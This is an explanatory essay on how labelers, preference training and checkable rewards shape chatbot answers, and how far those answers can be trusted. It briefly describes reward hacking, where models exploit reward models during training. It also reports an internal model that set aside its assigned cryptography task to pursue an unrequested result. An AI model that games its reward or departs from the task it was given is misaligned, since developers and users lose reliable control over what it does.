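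Open-ended requests for advice rarely have a most common whole answer, since no two labelers write the same 300 words about a family quarrel. A low temperature favors whatever usually comes next at each point, such as a conventional opening followed by the usual suggestions. The result may not resemble what any particular labeler would have written.

Finished chatbots also give similar answers even when the temperature isn't very low. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt from several versions of Olmo 3 at a temperature of 0.6. By one measure, the base model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers per prompt and the finished models about 1.8. Some of this drop is welcome because it comes from eliminating wrong answers. But on a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the drop remained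 when the researchers counted only correct answers.

The Think model lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity on a set of prompts that includes contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues link the loss to the fact that it learned from only two other models. If a chatbot gives the same advice 16 times, the reason may be only that it learned from few other models, so the repetition is poor evidence that many people would agree.

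### Which word fits which question

"Average" best describes a model's accuracy at temperature 1 if all its labelers answer the same mix of questions. It also fits style, where the model picks up habits from many writers and there is no correct answer. "Majority" fits short factual questions, such as the capital of a country, that many people have answered and on which their mistakes differ. If one wrong answer is popular, though, following the majority can lead the model to give it. "The relevant specialist" fits technical questions that mostly specialists write about.

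Requests for advice differ greatly from the tasks in the experiments that support these distinctions. Every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and every made-up fact has one right answer. The theory of majority voting requires a standard of correctness like these, and there may be none for whether someone should leave a secure job to start a business. The chess models could also learn from about a billion games, whereas InstructGPT had about 13,000 demonstrations, usually with only one answer per question. Most chess positions are unique after about 15 moves, so even the chess models had to generalize from similar positions. But a computer can check whether two positions are similar in the sense that the same move is good in both, while nobody can check in the same way whether two people's marriages are alike enough for the same advice.

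All three words can also apply to a single reply. If someone asks a chatbot about getting divorced, the deadline for a court filing may come from text by lawyers, the suggestion to tell the children together may come from what most people write, and the sympathetic opening may come from a style many labelers shared.

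## Where training goes beyond imitation

A vote among labelers can correct individual mistakes, but the result is still an answer that some of them would give. Preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks don't require anyone to write the answer.

### From rankings to rewards

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had models write several answers to the same prompt, mostly using versions trained only on demonstrations. A labeler ranked the answers, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. Because the labeler ranked answers instead of writing them, none of the labeler's own wording entered the training data at this stage.

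The researchers then trained a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is a language model with a changed last layer, so that it outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the answer the labeler preferred, *y<sub>l</sub>* the other one and *r* the score. The function σ converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a labeler would choose *y<sub>w</sub>*. Equal scores give 50 percent and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability is 73 percent and the loss 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

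When labelers disagree, the reward model learns an average of their preferences, much as the fine-tuned model learned an average of their writing. If 73 percent of them would choose the first of two answers, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores that answer about one point higher than the second.

Only differences between the reward model's scores matter, so OpenAI could choose where to put zero. It set zero at the mean score of the labelers' own demonstrations. A positive score therefore means that an answer scored higher than the labelers' demonstrations did on average.

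In the last step, the model receives about 31,000 prompts from customers, with no answers attached. It writes an answer to each, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The full reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the model trained on demonstrations:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

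Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π<sub>SFT</sub> is the probability the answer had after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the size of the penalty. OpenAI added the penalty because the reward model only approximates the labelers. It learned from answers like those the fine-tuned model writes, so it can give high scores to very different answers that people would dislike. When a model learns to exploit such errors, engineers call it reward hacking.

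The mathematics shows how far this goes beyond copying. The best possible model under this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the Paris example, 60 percent of labelers named the Eiffel Tower as the top sight, 25 percent the Louvre and 15 percent Notre-Dame. If labelers comparing answers tend to prefer the Louvre, and it scores one point more than the others, the probability that the model names it rises from 25 to 48 percent with β at 1. With β at 0.5 it rises to 71 percent, and with β at 0.1 to more than 99.9 percent, even though most labelers would have named another sight.

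Even an answer that almost nobody would write can become the model's most likely answer. If the fine-tuned model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it two points above every other answer, then with β at 0.1 its ideal probability is 99.8 percent. In practice, the model has to produce such an answer during training before the reward model can score it, and that may never happen.

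About 73 percent of the time, labelers preferred the finished InstructGPT's answer to that of the version trained only on demonstrations. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Meta's case for judging over writing

Meta made a broader argument for comparisons in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper released with its chat models. The company had set aside millions of fine-tuning examples from outside sources and got better results from far fewer examples that its own contractors wrote with care. It stopped collecting these at 27,540. The researchers then compared 180 answers written by people with answers from the fine-tuned model. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive", so Meta shifted its labelers toward comparisons and eventually collected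 1,418,091 of them.

In Meta's procedure, the labeler wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and indicated how much better it was. Meta collected these choices in weekly batches. As the model improved, its answers changed, and a reward model trained only on older answers would have become less accurate.

Touvron and colleagues give two reasons why comparisons work better than demonstrations. First, even good labelers write unevenly, and a model that imitates them also learns from their worst answers. Comparisons teach the reward model to give such answers low scores, so the language model gradually stops producing them. Second, the skill of the best writers limits what a model can learn from demonstrations, but people can recognize an answer better than any they could write. The researchers liken this to appreciating art without being an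 artist.

The claim about a limit is too strong as a general rule, since the chess models that learned from weak players outplayed them through a kind of majority voting. The claim about recognizing better work is plausible, but Meta supported it mainly with the analogy, and it holds better for some qualities than others. A labeler can tell which of two wedding speeches is funnier, but one who couldn't have calculated the tax on a house sale may not notice which of two calculations is wrong.

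When labelers had called one answer significantly better than the other, Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer 80.7 percent of the time. When they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, it did so 54.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Labelers also agreed with each other less on close pairs. Comparisons are therefore good for getting rid of bad answers, but probably less informative once a model's answers are all fairly good.

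For most of the project, Meta used its reward models in a simpler way than OpenAI had. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the one with the highest score, and the model then trained on that answer as if it were a demonstration. The model was still learning by imitation, but from its own best answers. Only the largest model generated answers for this process, and the smaller ones trained on the answers selected from it. Training this way sometimes made the model worse at particular tasks. The third version, for example, wrote worse rhymes than earlier ones, and Meta fixed this by bringing back the best answers from previous rounds.

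After such training, the model's answer is closer to what the average labeler would pick from many answers than to what that labeler would write. The answer can be much better as a result, but the standard for "better" still comes from labelers and the rules the company gave them.

### A taste for the familiar

No company asked labelers to favor familiar, predictable text, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that labelers do, as psychologists have found people do in general. The paper calls this typicality bias.

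To test this, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. For each answer they measured how probable a base model found the text, which is a reasonable estimate of how typical it is of human writing. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. In their formula, the reward is

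$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \,\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is how good the answer really is, π<sub>ref</sub> is the base model's probability for it, and α is the weight of typicality. If raters didn't care about typicality, α would be zero. The researchers estimated it at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

Some of this preference may be justified, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often predictable. The estimate would then count a reasonable preference for clarity as a bias.

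Whatever its cause, such a preference narrows what the model writes. With this reward, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the first matters. A low temperature also raises probabilities to a power greater than 1, and if α equals β, the effect is the same as a temperature of 0.5. But training makes this change in the model's parameters, so users get the narrower range of answers even at a temperature of 1.

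In the paper's illustration, a chatbot gets the same request for a coffee joke five times and always replies that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. When asked instead for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives five different ones. This method, which gives the paper its name, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by the paper's measure. Asking for probabilities may not be the reason, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked about as well, and sometimes better. Either way, the model could still produce the other jokes, and preference training had only made them unlikely.

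Other research links the narrowing to preference training, though not exclusively. Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers, depending on the model and the data, and they cite evidence that preference training reduces variety even with more preference data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. After this training, for 40 to 79 percent of *TruthfulQA* questions, a model's repeated answers all meant the same thing. Some of this consistency is desirable, because a factual question, such as one about cracked knuckles, should get the same answer every time.

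Touvron and colleagues observed a more selective effect in Llama 2. They drew 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at various temperatures. As preference training went on, the answers to factual prompts became nearly uniform even at high temperatures, while the answers to creative prompts stayed varied. Twenty prompts are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that preference training doesn't have to make creative answers uniform.

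Replacing the labelers with a language model would probably not remove the preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models acting as judges favor text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes what the model prefers as a judge. If so, much of that preference must come from pretraining, and therefore from ordinary human writing.

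### Rewards from a program

Human taste plays no direct part in training when a program can check the answer. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers trained a base model with 671 billion parameters without supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people tend to leave out of their written solutions the steps in which they doubted and checked their work.

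DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it ran the code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for using the tags, but the reward did not depend on how it reasoned. DeepSeek chose not to use a reward model here because a model tends to find ways to exploit one during long training.

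For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward, *r<sub>i</sub>*, with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive *A<sub>i</sub>* makes the attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If four attempts are right and get a reward of 1 while twelve are wrong and get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. *A<sub>i</sub>* is then 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

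Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. A small penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift without tying the model permanently to its starting point.

At the start of training, the model solved 15.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students. By the end, it solved 77.9 percent on a single attempt and 86.7 percent with a majority vote over several attempts. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and it used the word "wait" more often in its reasoning. Nobody had written examples of this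 behavior for its training.

Labelers did not set the standard of success, but the model was still partly influenced by answers from people and other models. DeepSeek says that the base model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The habit of saying "wait" and starting again may already have been present in that text.

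### New ability or better aim

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The difference is hard to see in scores for a single attempt. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average. With 200 attempts, it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Training that raises its success rate to 80 percent looks like it added a new ability, although the model could already produce the solution.

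Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

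DeepSeek's researchers take a similar view. They say the base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning and could produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning selected the good ones. The training method also suggests this, because the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

One good objection is that a right answer after hundreds of attempts may be luck. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63 percent of the time. The other is that short training may not reveal what longer training can do. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reported that a model trained for longer, on more varied tasks, solved some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts.

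On long problems, the two positions are closer than they appear. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99 percent, that chance rises to 37 percent. The base model could already do every step, so this can be called sharpening, but a user would reasonably call it a new ability because the base model would never complete the proof in practice.

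The dispute also matters less for Karpathy's claim than for the theory of training. Whether the model already had the ability from pretraining or gained it through its own attempts, no labeler wrote the solution.

### A proof that specialists had not found

By 2026, models were producing answers that no expert could have demonstrated for them. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm by Anthropic's model Claude that refutes two central assumptions of theoretical computer science.

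The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. After decades without a real improvement, researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The result matters because it disproves these assumptions, but it has no immediate practical use. For a million numbers, the gain on 3SUM would be about 1 percent even under ideal conditions.

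Claude's algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. It adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Claude's version leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Researchers had already proved that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for 3SUM and APSP. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

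An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, which nobody had asked for. The session produced 16 million tokens with no human input. The two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

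This result shows that the average-labeler picture doesn't describe everything a model can write. An average labeler could not have produced the algorithm in 30 minutes, and two leading specialists had not found it in years. The result still draws heavily on human work, including Schönhage's identity and the proofs that connect the problems, but that work came from published researchers, not people paid to write sample answers. The result doesn't show how much pretraining on that literature, later training, and the long working time each contributed to the success.

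### Requests that no program can check

Most people don't ask a chatbot for algorithms, and progress has been uneven. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy remarked that OpenAI's voice mode would fumble very simple questions while the company's best coding model could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. He said coding had progressed rapidly because programs offer a clear test of success, whereas writing is much harder to judge, and because businesses pay more for code, so AI companies concentrate on it.

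He had written in November 2025 that such training requires a task that can be restarted, attempted many times efficiently, and rewarded automatically on each attempt. Writing a spreadsheet formula meets all three conditions, because a program can run the formula on examples with known correct results. Answering a short factual question with an agreed answer also meets them, although someone has to supply that answer.

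A list of ten sights in Amsterdam only partly meets the conditions. A program could check that the places exist and are in the city, but not that they are the ten most worth seeing. Hardly anything can be checked in an answer about whether to leave a secure job. The result may take years to appear, nobody can go back and try the other choice, and people with different values would judge the result differently.

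DeepSeek had to deal with such requests when it turned its experiment into a usable assistant. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning. The company therefore developed R1 in stages and published scores for each. In the table, the mathematics scores are from the competition described above, and those in the last column are from a benchmark of which answers users would prefer.

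| Version | What the stage used | Mathematics | Following instructions | User preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checkable rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of example conversations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | More examples, including general writing | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Checkable rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

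These scores bear on a question Karpathy had left open, whether the habits that models learn on checkable tasks carry over to other requests. Between Dev1 and Dev2, training on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points but the preference score by less than 6. The score on a second preference benchmark fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The largest gain in preference came in the last stage, when DeepSeek added reward models for general requests. So the habits carried over little, at least in this model in early 2025. But preference benchmarks can miss improvements in substance, as when judges preferred LIMA-style answers that were usually wrong.

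DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the reward model when it trained on them for longer. For tasks without a reliable reward, the company used human annotation to create examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. A program that checks arithmetic can supervise millions of attempts, but a model of human preferences becomes less reliable the more another model is trained to score well on it.

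Some of that taste also came only indirectly from people. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

A rubric grades answers against a list of requirements, which makes it stricter than a judgment of taste but looser than a test with one right answer. A specialist who can't describe the perfect answer to a question about leaving a job can still require it to ask about savings, mention health insurance and avoid promising success. Another model can check an answer against each requirement, and a company can use the total score as a reward in training. The trained model's answer may be better organized and more complete than anything the specialist would have written in the same time. But the model gets no credit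 for including an important consideration that the specialist left off the list, and it is still rewarded for meeting a mistaken requirement.

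## What a chatbot's answer is evidence of

The argument behind Karpathy's comparison is that people usually judge advice by who gives it. They give little weight to a stock tip from a stranger on a train, however sure the stranger sounds. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer deserves as much trust as the people behind it, and few users would let hired labelers settle an important question.

Labelers are not the only source of a chatbot's answer. Text from web pages and other models also shapes it, and sometimes a program checked the model's work during training. These other sources make an answer more trustworthy only if they are more reliable than the labelers, and users usually can't tell which source a particular sentence came from.

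A stronger reply is that trust in a chatbot should depend on how often it has been right, not on who its labelers were. People rely on a thermometer because its readings have agreed with other good measurements, whatever its manufacturer knows about fevers, and they would stop if the readings no longer agreed. By this standard, having professors as labelers wouldn't justify trusting a chatbot that is usually wrong, but a chatbot that answers a certain kind of question correctly 98 percent of the time deserves trust on the next such question even if its labelers were bored and badly paid.

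### When a record can exist

The two grounds for trust are compatible, because the source of an answer can set a starting expectation that a record then corrects. Suppose that what a user knows about a chatbot's training justifies expecting 60 percent of its answers to be right, and that this expectation has the weight of ten checked answers. If 95 of the next 100 checked answers are right, the estimate becomes

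$$\frac{6+95}{10+100} \approx 0.92$$

After 100 checks, the initial estimate hardly matters. If nobody can check any answers, the estimate stays at 60 percent and rests only on the argument from source.

A great deal therefore depends on whether anyone can build a record of the chatbot's accuracy. For that, someone must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones without relying on the chatbot, the test questions must resemble the ones people will ask, and the system tested must be the one they use. The last condition is easy to overlook, since a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

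Personal experience is weaker evidence of a chatbot's accuracy than it feels. Someone who has checked 30 answers and found no mistakes can't conclude that the chatbot is practically always right, because its error rate could still be close to 10 percent. A chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time would get 30 answers in a row right about 4 percent of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1 percent with similar confidence takes about 300 correct answers in a row. Most users check far fewer, and they tend to notice mistakes on subjects they already know, where they need the chatbot least.

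Even when a model has a track record, knowing how it was made helps predict where that record will stop applying. For example, imitation can teach a model to state things it doesn't know, so a good score on questions about famous people is a poor guide to its answers about obscure people.

### Records on hard cases and easy questions

Medicine has some of the best records, because many cases have an established diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references correctly diagnosed 36 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians without those references scored 22 percent. On more typical emergency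 cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the procedure. The physician or AI system starts with a short description of the patient and must ask for everything else. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. The test therefore measures the choice of questions and laboratory tests, which a multiple-choice exam can't measure, as well as the final diagnosis.

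This result is hard to reconcile with the argument from source. If an answer could deserve no more trust than a physician who wrote sample answers for the model, a system built on such models shouldn't get more than twice as many cases right as physicians do. Its margin over the physicians is a reason to trust it on similar cases, regardless of who wrote its training data.

But the headline figure comes from a narrow test. The physicians worked alone, and Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists. The cases were simulations, so the scores don't show whether patients would recover faster. And MAI-DxO directs language models through a diagnosis step by step, whereas most people type a few symptoms into an ordinary chatbot.

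That last difference can be large. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Some of the models' knowledge was lost because users left out important details or didn't take up a correct suggestion. The models in that study are now old, but any model's track record still depends on how people use it as well as on the model itself.

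A model's record can also differ between parts of the same job. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. It recommends using such models for second opinions, in addition to a physician, until researchers have tested them on new patients. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A patient who asks "What else could this be?" is therefore asking for something the models do less well, even though it sounds easier.

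If a person can answer hard questions, that is usually good evidence that they can answer easy ones. A mathematician who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for language models. It used 544 prompts that are easy for most people, grouped into families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

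The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently on a whole family, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. They scored 100 percent when one success among several attempts was enough, so they were able to do the tasks but didn't do them every time.

A high score on single answers can hide how likely a model is to make a mistake over many answers. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time, and 30 in a row only 40 percent of the time. Someone who relies on even an excellent chatbot for a month of small tasks should therefore expect a few mistakes.

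Models probably fail at everyday questions less often than these figures suggest. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about questions typed as text. Still, they are a good reason not to infer a chatbot's record on simple tasks from its record on difficult ones.

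### From sums to politics

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. The model may have calculated the answer or memorized it, but either way anyone can check it by multiplying the two numbers. The user doesn't have to trust the labelers or the model's track record. Chatbots are well suited to questions like this because checking the answer takes much less work than finding it.

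Code is similar, but a test shows only that a program works on the cases tested. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100, so a user who tries it on the last ten years will find no error. Users can check a program more thoroughly by running it on both ordinary and unusual inputs and comparing the output with results worked out independently. A formal proof that a program such as Lean can verify leaves less room for such gaps, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the statement that matters.

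For a well-documented fact, such as the capital of Australia, a chatbot's answer mostly reflects what many people have written, as adjusted by later training. The answer is good evidence if those people had ways of finding out the fact and didn't all make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy on such facts by asking it thousands of questions and comparing its answers with reference works. A user can check a single answer in a reference work or, if the chatbot cites a page, open the page and look for the sentence that supports the claim, since even a real page may not contain it.

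Asking the same question again in a new conversation is an easy way to detect guessing, but it is less reliable for confirming an answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which was a clear sign that it was guessing. Three identical answers would have been weaker evidence that the date was correct, because a model can repeat a popular misconception every time.

A chatbot's list of sights in Paris reflects which places people write about most and what labelers treated as a good list. It is decent evidence that the Louvre is famous, but poor evidence that a visitor who has two small children and dislikes crowds will enjoy visiting. The user can check facts in the list, such as whether a museum is open on Tuesdays, and can mention the children to see how the list changes.

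A researcher could build a record even here, though it would take some effort. The researcher could give some travelers a chatbot's list and others a list from a good guidebook, without telling them where their list came from, and ask both groups afterward how they liked the trip. Including lists that labelers had spent an hour preparing would also test Karpathy's comparison. The trial would measure how well the lists suit travelers on average, so someone with unusual tastes would learn little from it.

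How to run a government depends on both facts and values. Whether a higher minimum wage has reduced employment in a particular country is a factual question, though a difficult one, but how much employment the country should risk for higher wages depends on what people value. A chatbot could in principle build a track record for its policy forecasts, because the results eventually come in, but not for its overall recommendations, because people who disagree about the goal will also disagree about whether a recommendation was right.

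The company's rules therefore matter most for this kind of question. According to The Decoder, Karpathy said that chatbots call something a debated question because labelers follow instructions to use such language. A user can easily mistake this wording for a finding that the evidence is evenly balanced. The wording may be accurate, but it is evidence of how the company wants its chatbot to treat the subject, and the chatbot could use the same wording for a dispute with strong evidence on one side. It is better to ask the chatbot for the best arguments on each side and then check their factual premises elsewhere. An argument can be good whoever made it, so its source matters less than the source of a bare recommendation.

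Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, used chatbots in roughly this way. The *Guardian* reported in August 2025 that he had told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* he often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should consider the opposite course.

The newspaper *Aftonbladet* ridiculed Prime Minister Kristersson for using AI tools. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that AI could not give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and simply reflected the views of the people who built it. She also warned that relying on it for simple matters could lead to overconfidence, and added, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister entered no sensitive information and used the tools only for a rough idea.

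Dignum's criticism combines the argument from source with one about authority. The argument about authority is sound, because a government's decisions need the consent of voters, and neither a chatbot nor, as Coyne argues, a lone annotator has any authority to make them. But Kristersson hadn't said that he let a chatbot decide. His staff could check what other countries have done, and an objection to his plan is useful if it holds up, wherever it came from. The more serious risk is that the chatbot would leave out an important objection and he wouldn't notice. An adviser might leave out the same objection, but advisers in a democracy are accountable to someone, and a prime minister can choose ones who disagree with each other.

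### Asking several chatbots

Chatbots from different companies can make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same web text and sometimes from each other's answers. Their developers may also buy data from the same suppliers. If a user puts a question to three of these chatbots and they all agree, that is much weaker evidence that the answer is right than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

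*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one collection of test results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Some of this overlap is easy to explain. Two related Llama models, one of which could also process images, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 percent of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models, so a user who consulted both would have thought they were getting two separate opinions.

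Agreement between two chatbots is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on 4 percent of the questions, and if those mistakes are also spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is wrong about one time in 49. If they are instead both wrong on 12 percent of the questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, an answer they agree on is wrong one time in 11. That is still better than a single chatbot, which is wrong one time in five.

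Adding more chatbots helps less and less. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of language models that grade other models' work, with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two of *n* judges have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

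independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two. A hundred would be worth 2.2, and no number of them could be worth more than about 2.3.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among these at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23 percent of them. On six of the questions, 36 models chose the same wrong option, and on another, all 37 did. The chance of all 37 agreeing at random is less than one in 10<sup>34</sup>. The official answers to some of these questions may be wrong and the models' answers right, but a user who sees only that the models agree cannot tell whether they are right or share a mistake.

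Choosing more accurate chatbots doesn't solve this, because accurate models are especially likely to make the same mistakes as each other. A user still does better with them because they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are harder to catch by comparing chatbots.

Researchers can't count wrong answers to open-ended requests, so they measure how similar the responses are. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models. They reported that the responses formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They concluded that models repeat themselves and that different models produce similar ideas.

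Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant idea rather than two. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6 percent, and some responses offered several comparisons. In a set of responses shared by the original researchers, 90.2 percent used a river and 3.3 percent used weaving. Of the twelve topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers, so the famous example exaggerates how alike the models' answers usually are.

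Their more important criticism concerns the comparison behind the broader claim. Jiang and colleagues used software to score how similar pairs of answers were, and compared the scores for answers to the same prompt with those for answers to unrelated prompts. But two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about something else. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but Jiang and colleagues had also counted a lot of ordinary resemblance as convergence.

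Neither study asked people to write metaphors under the same conditions. Many people would probably also compare time to a river, so it is unclear how much more alike chatbots are than human writers. Still, if four out of five chatbots suggest a river, each has produced a very common metaphor, and their agreement is not independent evidence that it is the best one. The same could be true when several chatbots recommend the same career move, but the user may not recognize that suggestion as a commonplace.

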